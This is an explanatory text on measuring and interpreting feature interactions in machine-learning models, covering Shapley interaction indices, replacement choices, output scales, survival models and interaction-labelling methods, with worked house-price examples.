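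They illustrated this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a person's income class from the most similar people in the data. When they plotted the Shapley values for age against age, the points scattered widely. The scatter shrank as they raised the cut-off. At a cut-off of ten, which is the number of features, the points formed a clear curve because the value for age then depended only on age.

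High-order interactions don't necessarily make a model accurate. In one comparison on four datasets, nearest-neighbour classifiers had very high degrees of interaction but tended to be less accurate than additive models, which have no interactions. High-order interactions also don't always make a model hard to explain, since one can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by showing the neighbours.

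Estimating high-order interactions is difficult even with few features, because each group's value is an average over a sample of data. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which contain one interaction of a chosen order and nothing else. With up to a million samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely and detect a seven-way interaction reliably, but they could not measure the seven-way interaction precisely. With too few samples, the estimates included lower-order effects that the function does not contain. An unexpected main effect in a high-order explanation may therefore be a sampling error.

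### Pure, partial and full effects

Fumagalli and colleagues arrange explanation methods by how much of the larger interactions they include. A feature's pure effect is the change in output when it becomes known and no other feature is known. Its full effect is the change when all other features are already known. A partial effect, such as the Shapley value, averages over the situations in between. The same three versions exist for interactions, but they use the second difference instead of the simple change.

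| | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, for the big house in a good location | 75 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Garage, in the luxury rule | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Garage and garden interaction, in the luxury rule | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

*(The partial interaction is the Shapley interaction index.)*

A feature's pure effect is its own entry in the complete list. Its full effect also includes the whole entry for every group that contains the feature, while its Shapley value includes only an equal share of each of those entries. Full effects count an interaction once for every feature in it, so the four full effects in the luxury rule sum to 4.

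This is why common methods can disagree about the same feature. Partial dependence shows a feature's pure effect. Permutation importance measures its full effect on the model's performance, by how much worse the model predicts after an analyst shuffles that feature's values. A feature that matters only in combination with others can therefore look irrelevant by partial dependence and essential by permutation importance. On the California housing data, Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of a boosted-tree model's predictions but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

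They also examined a language model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects. It lowers the rating on its own, but in this sentence it shifts the emphasis from "bad" to "enjoyable". Reporting only one of these effects would be correct but incomplete. For the owner thinking of demolishing a garage, the full effect is the relevant one, because the other features of the house stay as they are.

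### What the calculation costs

Computing a pure or full effect requires only two group values for a single feature and 2^s for an interaction among s features. Computing a partial effect exactly generally requires all 2^p. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) present *shapiq*, an open-source Python package that computes 18 such indices and related quantities exactly for small problems and offers several sampling methods for larger ones. For benchmark problems with up to 16 features, they calculated and stored all the group values, up to 65,536 per problem, so that other researchers can check sampling methods against correct answers. No single sampling method was best in all the areas they tested.

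The number of model evaluations also depends on the index. Tsai and colleagues counted how many each one needed to estimate pairwise interactions to a fixed accuracy:

| Data | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 15 words | 887 | 2,781 | 3,960 |
| Bank marketing, 17 features | 894 | 7,368 | 10,422 |

Faith-Shap has the advantage because it can be estimated by regression, which uses every sampled group to fit all its values at once. The other two indices were estimated by sampling random orders. The comparison reflects the estimation methods as well as the indices, and better methods for the other two could narrow the gap.

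Decision trees let us compute interactions exactly without listing all groups of features. Each leaf is a rule that, like the luxury rule, applies only if every condition on the path to it holds. One can write down the interactions of such a rule directly and add them up over the leaves. Muschalik and colleagues use this structure in TreeSHAP-IQ, an algorithm that computes Shapley interactions of any order. They also call for user studies of whether people understand a model better when they see higher-order explanations. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) uses the averaging over q described above and replaces the sum over all groups with an integral that a computer can evaluate at selected points.

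*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses trees to approximate interactions in other kinds of models. Its method, ProxySHAP, evaluates the model on a sample of groups of features, trains boosted trees to predict the resulting values, and computes the trees' interactions exactly. Because the trees don't match the model perfectly, an optional last step estimates the interactions in the remaining error by sampling. On 54 datasets, ProxySHAP was more accurate than the best earlier methods, often by orders of magnitude.

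The optional correction doesn't always help. For interactions of order k among n features, with k at least two, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of sampled groups. With 1,000 features, the correction therefore needs far more than 1,000 samples for pairwise interactions and far more than a million for three-way interactions. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for problems with fewer than 30 features. Without it, the method can handle more than 1,000 features, but its errors no longer vanish as the sample grows. Many of the models they explained were boosted trees, which could favour a method based on trees, although the method also did well on neural networks.

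### Interactions in long texts

Explaining language models requires methods that can handle many features, because every word, sentence or document in the input can count as one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", in which "never" and "fails" interact much as "not" and "good" do in "not good". Earlier interaction indices could handle about 20 inputs, while SPEX can handle about 1,000.

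SPEX relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible interactions noticeably affect the output. It hides selected combinations of words and records how the output changes. It chooses the combinations using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. SPEX treats the important interactions as the message, so it can find them without testing every group of words. With the published settings, an input of 1,000 words needs tens of thousands of model calls, compared with 2^1000 possible groups.

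SPEX uses a Fourier transform rather than searching for pure effects directly. An earlier algorithm did search for them directly, and it failed in practice because small irregularities in the model's output accumulated. Calculating the pure effect of ten features means adding and subtracting 1,024 group values, and the error in each one counts in full. Each Fourier coefficient is an average over all groups, so errors tend to cancel. However, a simple rule can need more terms in this form. The luxury rule has one non-zero pure effect but sixteen Fourier coefficients, each with a magnitude of 1/16.

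Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of reading questions. SPEX reproduced the models' outputs on partly hidden inputs up to 20 percent better than methods that assign one number to each feature. On questions that require facts from several articles, the interactions it found matched the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. The models tested were small (the larger had three billion parameters), so the results are weak evidence that interactions in the largest models are equally sparse.

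Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), aims to use fewer model calls. It also fits trees to the sampled outputs, but then extracts Fourier coefficients from the trees. Thies and colleagues note that the time this step takes can grow exponentially with tree depth. ProxySHAP avoids this step, and in their tests with more than 1,000 features, it estimated pairwise interactions more accurately and in less time.

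## How correlated features and the output scale change the split

All the indices for larger groups are computed from v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known. To compute v(S), an analyst has to decide how to fill in the unknown features when they are correlated with the known ones, and whether to measure the output as, say, a probability or its logarithm. Either decision can change the size of an interaction, and even its sign, without any change to the model.

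### Marginal and conditional replacement

Suppose most of the big houses in a town are in good locations. Of every ten houses, four are big and in a good location, four are small and in a bad location, one is big and in a bad location, and one is small and in a good location. The model is still the original house table, but its average prediction is now 265.

There are two ways to work out the average prediction for a house when we know only that it is big. Marginal replacement makes all ten houses big and leaves their locations as they are, as partial dependence does. Half the locations are good, so the result is (400 + 250) / 2 = 325. Conditional replacement uses only the five houses that really are big. Four of them have a good location, so the result is (4 × 400 + 250) / 5 = 370. If we know only that the location is good, the two results are 300 and 360. The prediction for a big house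 in a good location then splits as follows:

| Replacement | Average | Location | Size | Interaction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 265 | +35 | +60 | +40 | 400 |
| Conditional | 265 | +95 | +105 | −65 | 400 |

The conditional interaction is negative because the two features share information. A big house probably has a good location, so the conditional main effect of size includes some of the value of a good location, and vice versa. The interaction subtracts the value that is counted twice in the main effects.

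For the same reason, conditional replacement can give a nonzero interaction for a model that has none. For example, the model is additive if the big house in a good location costs 300. Marginal replacement then gives an interaction of 0, but conditional replacement gives −45.

Fumagalli and colleagues derive formulas for both splits when the features follow a normal distribution. Take the model f = x₁·x₂, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is r. Under marginal replacement, we fix x₁ and average over all values of x₂. Their mean is 0, so the average product is also 0 and the partial dependence on x₁ is a flat line. Under conditional replacement, we average only over values of x₂ that occur together with the given x₁. Their mean is r·x₁, so the average product is r·x₁². Subtracting the model's overall average, r, leaves a main effect of r(x₁² − 1), which is a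 U-shaped curve when r is positive.

With r = 0.5 and both features equal to 2, the prediction is 4. Marginal replacement splits this into an average of 0.5, two main effects of −0.5 each, and an interaction of 4.5. Conditional replacement gives an average of 0.5, two main effects of 1.5 each, and an interaction of 0.5. An analyst using marginal replacement would therefore report that the model works almost entirely through the interaction, while one using conditional replacement would report mostly main effects. The two methods always agree when the features are independent.

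### True to the model or true to the data

The usual names for the two positions come from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). Marginal replacement is true to the model because, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, it credits only features that the model uses. Conditional replacement is true to the data because it preserves the correlations among the inputs.

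The argument for marginal replacement is that an explanation of a model should describe what the model does with its inputs. Suppose every big house in the town has a second bathroom, no small house does, and the model ignores bathrooms. Changing the number of bathrooms never changes a prediction, so marginal replacement gives this feature zero. Under conditional replacement, a second bathroom implies that the house is big, so the feature gets the same main effect as size, 105. The Shapley value of size falls from 72.5 to 41.7, and the bathroom feature also gets 41.7. An owner might wrongly conclude that adding a bathroom would raise the predicted price. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal replacement for almost all uses, because conditional replacement confuses association with causation.

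The argument for conditional replacement is that marginal replacement asks the model about inputs that never occur. To find the marginal effect of a person's height, for example, one might combine the height of an adult with the weight of a baby. The model had no such cases in training, so its output there may be arbitrary, yet it counts in the average. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland took this position for risk management, where they argued that such inputs lead to implausibly large numbers for highly correlated features. (The same problem produced the squared H-statistic of 1.33 in the town without big houses in good locations.)

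It can also be right to credit a feature that the model doesn't use. For example, a lender's model may leave out applicants' ethnicity but use their postcode, which is correlated with ethnicity. Marginal replacement would give ethnicity zero credit, but conditional replacement can show that ethnicity helps to predict the model's decisions, which a regulator would want to know.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* concludes that neither method is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. This seems correct, because the methods suit different questions. An owner planning an extension wants to know how the prediction changes if the size changes and the location doesn't. Marginal replacement is the better method for this, provided that the model was trained on enough houses like the extended one. Someone who knows only that a house is big, and wants to guess its predicted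 price, should take into account that it probably has a good location.

Conditional replacement is also harder to carry out because it requires estimating how the unknown features are distributed for every group of known features. When the group is large, few or no rows in the data may match the known values.

### A functional ANOVA for dependent features

In 2007 Giles Hooker proposed a decomposition that avoids much of this dilemma. As Ferrere and colleagues describe it, the method finds the terms whose sum is closest to the model's output, measured by squared error weighted by how common each input is. Under a condition called hierarchical orthogonality, each term must also be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. If either feature is fixed at any value, a pairwise interaction must therefore average to zero over the data with that value.

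In the town with ten houses, the condition allows only one interaction term. It is +10 for the two common kinds of house and −40 for the two rare kinds. Among the five houses in good locations, four have +10 and one has −40, so the values add up to zero. Subtracting this term from the prices leaves an additive table, and the split for the big house in a good location is 265 + 50 + 75 + 10. Purification enforces the same condition when its weights are the frequencies in the data. For the product of two normal features, Hooker's main effect is r/(1 + r²) × (x₁² − 1), slightly smaller than the conditional one.

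As long as every combination of values can occur, only one decomposition meets the condition. This removes the main objection to conditional replacement. If a model doesn't use bathrooms, one can decompose it using only location and size and set every term that includes bathrooms to zero. The result meets the condition, so it must be Hooker's decomposition. By the same argument, an additive model has no interaction terms. The weights come from the data, so predictions for very rare inputs have little influence.

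The drawback is that the variances of the terms no longer add up to the total variance. In the town, location has a variance of 2,500, size 5,625 and the interaction 400, but the total is 13,025. The other 4,500, more than a third of the total, arises because good locations and big houses tend to occur together. Nothing in the model determines how to divide it between location and size.

For years, the decomposition was also hard to compute because its terms were defined only as the solution to a constrained optimisation problem. Two papers from 2026 give explicit building blocks. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* covers features with a finite number of categories. Each building block is a pattern of plus and minus signs divided by the probability of the combination. In the town, the interaction is 4 / 0.4 = 10 for a common kind of house and −4 / 0.1 = −40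 for a rare kind. Averaging over the data multiplies each value of a building block by the probability of its combination, which cancels the denominator and leaves only the signs, which add up to zero.

Ferrere and colleagues extend this to continuous features by replacing the signs with polynomials and the probabilities with densities. The analyst can then estimate the terms by least-squares regression on the model's predictions, without access to the model's internals. Main effects and pairwise interactions estimated this way reached a reconstruction R² above 0.8 on all six datasets in the paper. The estimated terms also came close to meeting the orthogonality condition, but the paper presents the estimator as a proof of concept and does not analyse its statistical error.

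The categorical paper shows that main effects alone can reproduce almost all of a model's variance or almost none of it. They reproduced practically all of the variance for a model that separates edible from poisonous mushrooms, 45 percent for the board game Connect-4, 36 percent for the video game Dota 2, and only 0.3 percent for poker hands. The poker result makes sense because the value of a hand depends on how its cards match, so knowing a single card helps very little in predicting it.

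When two features are always equal, some combinations never occur, so one can assign the features' whole effect to either of them without changing the prediction for any real case. The categorical paper resolves such ties by preferring terms with fewer features. In the town without big houses in good locations, a constant and two main effects fit the three existing prices of 150, 250 and 200 exactly, so the interaction is zero under this rule. The model's prediction of 600 for a big house in a good location doesn't affect the result. This is reasonable for describing the existing houses, but it would mislead the owner of a small house in a good location who is considering an extension.

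### One model on three scales

Even with independent features, the interaction depends on how one measures the output. Models of yes-or-no outcomes often add up effects in log-odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the logarithm of this ratio. Suppose that each of two features adds 1 to the log-odds when it is present, and that the log-odds are 0 when both are absent:

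| Scale | Neither feature | Either one | Both | Interaction (second difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Odds | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | +2.95 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | −0.08 |

The same model can have no interaction, a positive one or a negative one, depending on the output scale and the starting log-odds. If two features each add 1 to the log-odds, they don't interact on that scale. In probabilities, when the log-odds start at 0, either feature alone adds 23 percentage points, but adding it to the other adds only 15, because there is less room left below 100 percent. This is an interaction of −0.08. It becomes +0.08 if the log-odds start at −2 and exactly zero if they start at −1. An explanation of a classifier therefore has to state its scale.

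Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, illustrates this with the decision to buy a house, which depends on how much you like the house and how good an investment it is. If the two are independent, the amount you would pay is the sum of their contributions. But if you love the house, you will almost certainly buy it, so making it a slightly better investment hardly changes the probability that you buy. He calls interactions that come only from the shape of the scale "mechanical", and those in which one feature really alters the influence of another "conceptual".

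The conceptual interaction can have the opposite sign from the total interaction. Simonsohn adds a positive product term, 0.25·x₁·x₂, to a model in which both features raise the log-odds. When x₂ rises from 1 to 2, the effect of x₁ on the probability still falls by 8 percentage points, because the negative mechanical interaction outweighs the positive conceptual one.

### Interactions that another scale can remove

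On a logarithmic scale, the interaction in the house table shrinks but does not vanish. A large house costs 67 percent more than a small one in a bad location and 100 percent more in a good one. The second difference of the logarithms is ln(400) − ln(200) − ln(250) + ln(150) = ln(1.2), or about 0.18. If the four kinds of house are equally common, the interaction's share of the variance falls from 7.1 percent to 1.6 percent.

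Another scale removes the interaction completely. If we replace the prices 150, 200, 250 and 400 with the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3, a good location always adds 1 and size always adds 2. Ranks keep the order of the houses but change the distances between them. The reversed house table, with prices of 100, 250, 300 and 350, puts the four kinds of house in the same order, so they get the same ranks. The two tables have interactions of opposite sign, but someone who only wants to rank the houses can treat both as additive.

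No order-preserving scale can remove an interaction that changes the direction of an effect. If a garden raises the price in a suburb and lowers it in the city centre, it will do so on every such scale. Nor can such a scale remove an interaction in which a feature has an effect in one situation and none in another, as a garage does in the luxury rule. For two features with two values each, if each feature always changes the output in the same direction, some order-preserving scale makes the model additive. With more values per feature, a constant direction is still necessary but not sufficient.

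An interaction can matter even if a change of scale removes it. A seller receives money, not ranks or logarithms, so the extra 100 for size in a good location is real. However, removable interactions are weaker evidence that two features work together in some special way.

### How economists misread interaction terms

In 2003 Chunrong Ai and Edward Norton published a survey of how economists interpret interactions in models such as logit and probit, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, report that it covered 13 economics journals from 1980 to 2000 and found 72 articles that used interaction terms in nonlinear models. None of them interpreted the coefficient of the interaction term correctly. Mize (2019), in *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting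 Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, gives the same count and result but quotes the original as covering 1980 to 1999.

The mistake was to read the coefficient of the product term as the interaction in the probability. For two continuous features, with coefficients β₁ and β₂ and a product coefficient β₁₂, the interaction in the probability is

β₁₂ F′(u) + (β₁ + β₁₂x₂)(β₂ + β₁₂x₁) F″(u)

where u is the weighted sum and F is the curve that turns it into a probability. The interaction can differ from zero when β₁₂ is zero, because the second part remains. Its size and sign can vary from person to person. And a significance test on β₁₂ does not test it. In a logit model without a product term, if both features raise the probability, the interaction is positive for people with a probability below 50 percent and negative for those above it.

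Reporting odds ratios doesn't solve the problem. Norton and colleagues point out that the exponential of β₁₂ is a ratio of two odds ratios, although researchers commonly read it as an odds ratio. *Stata tip 134* (2019) compares four measures of an interaction after a logit model, the difference and the ratio, each computed for probabilities and for odds. In the example with log-odds of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the difference measure is −0.08 for probabilities and +2.95 for odds. The ratio measure is 0.82 for probabilities and exactly 1 for odds, which means no interaction.

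Mize found the same habit in sociology. Of 53 articles on nonlinear interactions published in the *American Sociological Review* between 2004 and 2016, 50 used only the product term's coefficient to judge whether the interaction was significant. These articles appeared after Ai and Norton had published their warning and the correct formula, so that publication had done little to change practice in the journal.

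However, whether the coefficient is the wrong number depends on the question. Mize states that he assumes researchers want to explain probabilities. Simonsohn gives the example of texting parents when a student misses homework. If a school wants to know whose chances of an A will improve, it needs the interaction in probabilities, because students who would get an A anyway cannot gain. If a researcher uses grades only as a sign of how involved students are, the coefficient is more informative.

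Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Ai and Norton suggested computing the interaction in the probability for each person and reporting the average. In *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, William Greene replied that tests of such effects are not necessarily informative and suggested ways to examine them without testing. Simonsohn shows that an average can be unhelpful with a product-term example in which the interaction is +0.11 in one range and −0.08 in another, so the average of +0.015 describes neither range. Plotting the interaction across the range of predictions, as Greene recommends, would show both.

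### Survival models

Models of how long patients live raise both problems. Two common outputs of these models are the hazard and the survival function. The hazard is the momentary risk of an event, such as death, among people who have not yet had it. The survival function is the probability of reaching a given time without the event. In the standard Cox model, features add up on the logarithm of the hazard, usually without interactions. In *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove that the hazard and the survival function of such a model still contain interactions, even when the features are independent.

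For example, suppose that the hazard is constant at 0.1 per year and that each of two risk factors doubles it. On the log scale, the factors simply add. The hazards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which gives an interaction of +0.1. The interaction in the survival probability even changes sign over time:

| Time | Neither factor | Either one | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.670 | −0.06 |
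| 5 years | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.135 | +0.01 |
| 10 years | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.018 | +0.12 |

Having both factors lowers survival by more than the sum of their separate effects after one year, but by less than that sum after ten years, because most people with even one factor have died by then. The model contains no biological process that reverses over the years, though a doctor who saw only the last column might look for one.

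The choice of statistical model, like the choice of output, can change whether two risk factors interact. In a Cox model, an interaction is a departure from multiplying hazards, while in an additive hazard model it is a departure from adding them. If the hazard is 0.1 with neither risk factor, 0.2 with either one alone and 0.4 with both, the factors interact in the additive model but not in the Cox model.

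Langbein and colleagues' method, SurvSHAP-IQ, computes Shapley interactions separately at each point in time to show how they change. It can be applied to the survival function, which patients and doctors find easier to interpret than a log-hazard, but the results then include interactions that come from using that scale.

Langbein and colleagues consider a feature that the model ignores but that is correlated with one whose effect changes over time. They prove that on the log-hazard scale, marginal replacement gives the ignored feature zero effect at all times, while conditional replacement gives it a nonzero effect. With conditional replacement, a blood test that the model never uses could therefore seem to matter more in the first year after diagnosis than in the fifth.

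## What an interaction value does not tell the reader

Even after an analyst fixes the reference and output scale, an interaction value does not show how two features act on each other. In Oh's example, two opposite rules produce the same value. His features are numbers above or below 0.5, but the same arithmetic applies to houses.

Suppose an OR model recommends a house (outputs 1) if it is big or in a good location, and an AND model recommends it only if both are true. The four combinations of size and location are equally common. We explain the OR model's output for a big house in a good location, and the AND model's output for a small house in a good location.

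| Average output when we know | OR rule, good/big | AND rule, good/small |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Location only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Size only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Pairwise interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 | 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 |

An interaction value of −0.25 can describe two different situations. Under the OR rule, either feature is enough for a recommendation, so the first house's good location adds nothing once we know that the house is big. The house would still be recommended if it lost one of these two advantages. Under the AND rule, the second house's good location has no effect because a small house is never recommended, but an extension that made the house big would get it recommended.

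Location also has the same main effect (0.25) and Shapley value (0.125) in both cases, so those numbers don't help the reader tell the cases apart. The two explanations differ only in the numbers for size, whose main effect is +0.25 for the big house and −0.25 for the small one.

### What the sign depends on

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, describe the usual way to read a signed interaction value: positive means synergy, where features achieve more together, and negative means redundancy, where they overlap. The two rules show how unreliable this is:

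| House | Interaction, OR rule | Interaction, AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Good/big | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Good/small | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Bad/big | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Bad/small | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The AND and OR rules each give a positive interaction value for half of the houses and a negative value for the other half. As in the house table, the interaction part of a product term c·x₁·x₂ is c(x₁ − mean of x₁)(x₂ − mean of x₂). If G is 1 for a good location and B is 1 for a big house, the AND rule is GB, so c is 1, and the OR rule is G + B − GB, so c is −1. Under both rules, the sign of the interaction value depends on c and on whether each feature is above or below its mean.

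A negative coefficient can therefore give a positive interaction. Oh's benchmark includes the function 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃, with features spread evenly between 0 and 1. As x₂ rises, x₁ raises the output less and eventually lowers it. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, the interaction is −5 × (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.1 − 0.5) = +0.8. The plus sign means that x₁ has a more positive effect on the output here than it does on average, because x₂ is low. A reader who took it to mean that x₁ and x₂ reinforce each other would conclude the opposite of what the model does.

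The sign is reliable when the case meets every condition and the reference meets none. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested this on language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. He gave them rules for sorting medical notes, such as treating a case as urgent if the note contains either of two code words (OR) or only if it contains both (AND). His explanations delete words, so the reference contains no code words. With both words in the note, an OR rule gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 and an AND rule gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. When the models followed the rule, the Shapley interaction index had the correct sign for 99 percent of the two-word OR rules and all of the AND rules.

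When more than two inputs interact, the sign of a pair's interaction value may carry no information about that pair. Aghilar and colleagues study a function of three yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing one or two of them leaves the average output at ½, so the whole effect belongs to the group of three. The Shapley interaction index still gives every pair +¼ or −¼. If we explain the output itself, that sign shows only whether the output is 1 or 0. Aghilar and colleagues also state that the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap give each pair zero, which is right if the explanation includes groups of three. If it stops at pairs, these indices also divide the three-way effect among the pairs.

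Some researchers replace the signed value with several numbers. Aghilar and colleagues measure how much a feature improves the prediction (its gain) in different contexts. A feature's redundancy is its gain alone minus its smallest gain in any context, and its synergy is its largest gain minus its gain alone. If we treat the models' outputs above as the correct answers, location has a redundancy of 0.25 and no synergy in the OR case, and no redundancy and a synergy of 0.25 in the AND case. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defines separate AND and OR interactions. With a reference that meets no conditions, a single OR term of 1 then describes the OR rule, replacing two main effects of 1 and an interaction of −1.

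An interaction value also doesn't show the interaction's shape. The slope with respect to x₁ depends only on x₂ in 2x₁x₂², but on both features in sin(πx₁x₂). Heiß and colleagues note that most existing methods only detect interactions or measure their strength. Their method, SAILS, sorts interactions into those that are linear in the chosen feature, those that are a product of two separate functions, and the rest, then picks a suitable plot for each. It works less well when features are strongly correlated.

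### Four evaluations and six labels

Oh's method gives each feature a label that describes how it acts in one prediction. For every background row, which is a case drawn from the training data, it runs the model on four inputs: the case being explained, that case with the feature's value taken from the background row, the background row with only the feature's value taken from the case, and the unchanged background row. Averaging the differences over the background rows gives three effects:

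- The standalone effect, A, is the feature's pure effect, with all other features at their background values.
- The in-context effect, B, is its full effect, with all other features at the case's values.
- The remaining-feature effect, C, is the change when all other features take the case's values and the feature itself keeps its background value.

The interaction effect is B − A. It covers everything between the feature and all the others together, so the analyst does not need to know which feature is the partner. The method then applies six rules in order, using a threshold for the smallest effect that matters, by default a tenth of the standard deviation of the output:

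1. The feature is inactive if neither A nor B exceeds the threshold.
2. It is standalone if A and B differ by no more than the threshold, or by no more than a tenth of the larger effect.
3. It is reversed if A and B both exceed the threshold and have opposite signs.
4. It is amplified if B is larger than A in magnitude.
5. It is redundant if B is smaller and C has the same sign as A and is at least half as large as the interaction.
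6. Otherwise it is gated, meaning that the other features weaken its effect or switch it off without replacing it.

Location has A = 0.25 and B = 0 in both of the opening cases, but C is +0.25 under the OR rule and −0.25 under the AND rule, so location is redundant under OR and gated under AND. In the AND case, the small size has the label "amplified" because it lowers the output by 0.25 on average and by 0.5 when the location is good. The two features in a pair can therefore have different labels even though they share one interaction value.

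For the original house prices, with the average as reference, the method gives:

| House | Interaction | Location, A and B | Label | Size, A and B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good/big | +25 | +50, +75 | Amplified | +75, +100 | Amplified |
| Good/small | −25 | +50, +25 | Gated | −75, −100 | Amplified |
| Bad/big | −25 | −50, −75 | Amplified | +75, +50 | Gated |
| Bad/small | +25 | −50, −25 | Redundant | −75, −50 | Redundant |

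The good/big and bad/small houses both have an interaction of +25. The model adds an extra 100 for a big house in a good location, so in the good/big house each advantage raises the prediction more because the other is present. Either drawback alone is enough to lose that 100, so in the bad/small house each drawback lowers the prediction less because the other is present.

Fitted models often change in small steps, so a single background row can make an additive feature look as if it interacts. To reduce this problem, Oh applies the rules to averages, repeats the labelling on 300 random resamples of the background rows, and reports the most common label and how often it occurred. On three kinds of fitted model, these labels matched those for the true function in 95 percent of cases. A simpler method, which labelled each background row and took the majority, matched in only 42 to 52 percent.

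### How much the labels add

To test the labels, Oh wrote functions in which the role of one feature is known, such as AND and OR rules, and fitted a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network to noisy data from each. He compared his method with labels derived from k-SII, which corrects single-feature values so that all the values sum to the prediction. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

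| Method | Amplified | Reversed | Standalone | Gated | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh's method | 98 | 100 | 97 | 76 | 74 |
| k-SII, the feature's own value and its pair value | 99 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| k-SII, plus the sum for all other features | 98 | 100 | 95 | 73 | 89 |
| k-SII, plus the sign of the partner's effect | 99 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 99 |

This version got two zeros because it has no way to choose between the two labels, so it gets no credit for either. SHAP interaction values scored zero for the same reason. These zeros can look worse than guessing, because always answering "redundant" would have been right for every redundant case.

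The last two rows matter more for judging the method, because they show that Shapley values can produce the same labels about as accurately as Oh's own calculation once the rules also use the contribution of the other features. When the rules used the sum for all other features, k-SII was right in 88 to 91 percent of all cases, depending on the model, compared with 86 to 88 percent for Oh's calculation. Oh accepts this and describes the labels as his main contribution, since they can be added to existing indices.

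He also used four real datasets to check whether the labels add anything to ordinary SHAP values. He compared pairs of SHAP values that had the same sign and were within 10 percent of each other, either for two features or for the same feature in two predictions. Between 45 and 57 percent of these pairs had different labels. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 for two wines, but it was standalone in one prediction and amplified in the other. The comparison used only the 812 of 3,360 entries with a clear label other than inactive, so the percentages do not apply to all features in an explanation.

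The labels depend on the threshold. In the house table the threshold is about 9, and raising it to 30 would make all eight labels standalone. In Oh's tests on fitted models, lowering the threshold from a tenth to a hundredth of the standard deviation cut agreement with the true function from 95 percent to between 60 and 70 percent. He recommends reporting the threshold with every explanation.

Another weakness of the rule that separates redundant from gated is that it uses the total effect of the remaining features, including those that have nothing to do with the interaction. Suppose that half of all houses have a garden, which adds 200 to any price, and that the small house in a good location has one. For location, C rises from −75 to +25, and the label changes from gated to redundant, although the garden does not interact with any other feature. Oh's test functions for these two labels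 have no such extra feature, so his benchmark would not reveal this weakness.

Oh did not test the labels on people. Delaunay tested whether the signs of interactions help an observer predict a model's decisions, but his observers were four other language models. When he added the signs to the explanations, one observer improved from 80 to 98 percent correct and another from 75 to 96 percent. The third barely improved, and the fourth did not improve.

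### Smoking and body-mass index

Readers need a feature's standalone effect to interpret the size of an interaction, as Oh's model of medical insurance charges shows. For the smokers among 50 test cases, smoking by itself raised the predicted charge by about $18,800 on average. The interaction between smoking and body-mass index added $7,198 for smokers with an index of 30 or more and subtracted $8,804 for smokers below 30. In total, smoking therefore raised the prediction by roughly $26,000 in the higher-index group and $10,000 in the lower-index group.

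Smoking raises the charge considerably for people with a low body-mass index, but by less than the average effect in the reference data. A reader who saw only the −$8,804 might conclude that a low body-mass index makes smoking harmless, or even that smoking lowers the charge. As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status and left everything else the same. The resulting changes in the prediction correlated at 0.96 with the in-context effects. The figure for the heavier group comes from only seven people, and all of these numbers describe only the model.

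### Finding interactions that are known to exist

Oh tested how well different methods find interactions, using seven functions that each had eight features and known interactions. He trained models on 3,000 noisy rows from each function. If a function had two interacting pairs, he checked how many of the two top-ranked pairs were correct. His method and k-SII were almost perfect when he applied them directly to the true functions, so the errors below arise when the methods are applied to the fitted models.

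| Model | Oh's method | k-SII | SHAP interaction values | H-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.95 | – | 0.15 |

*(The H-statistic ranks pairs once for the whole model. The other columns are averages over rankings for single predictions.)*

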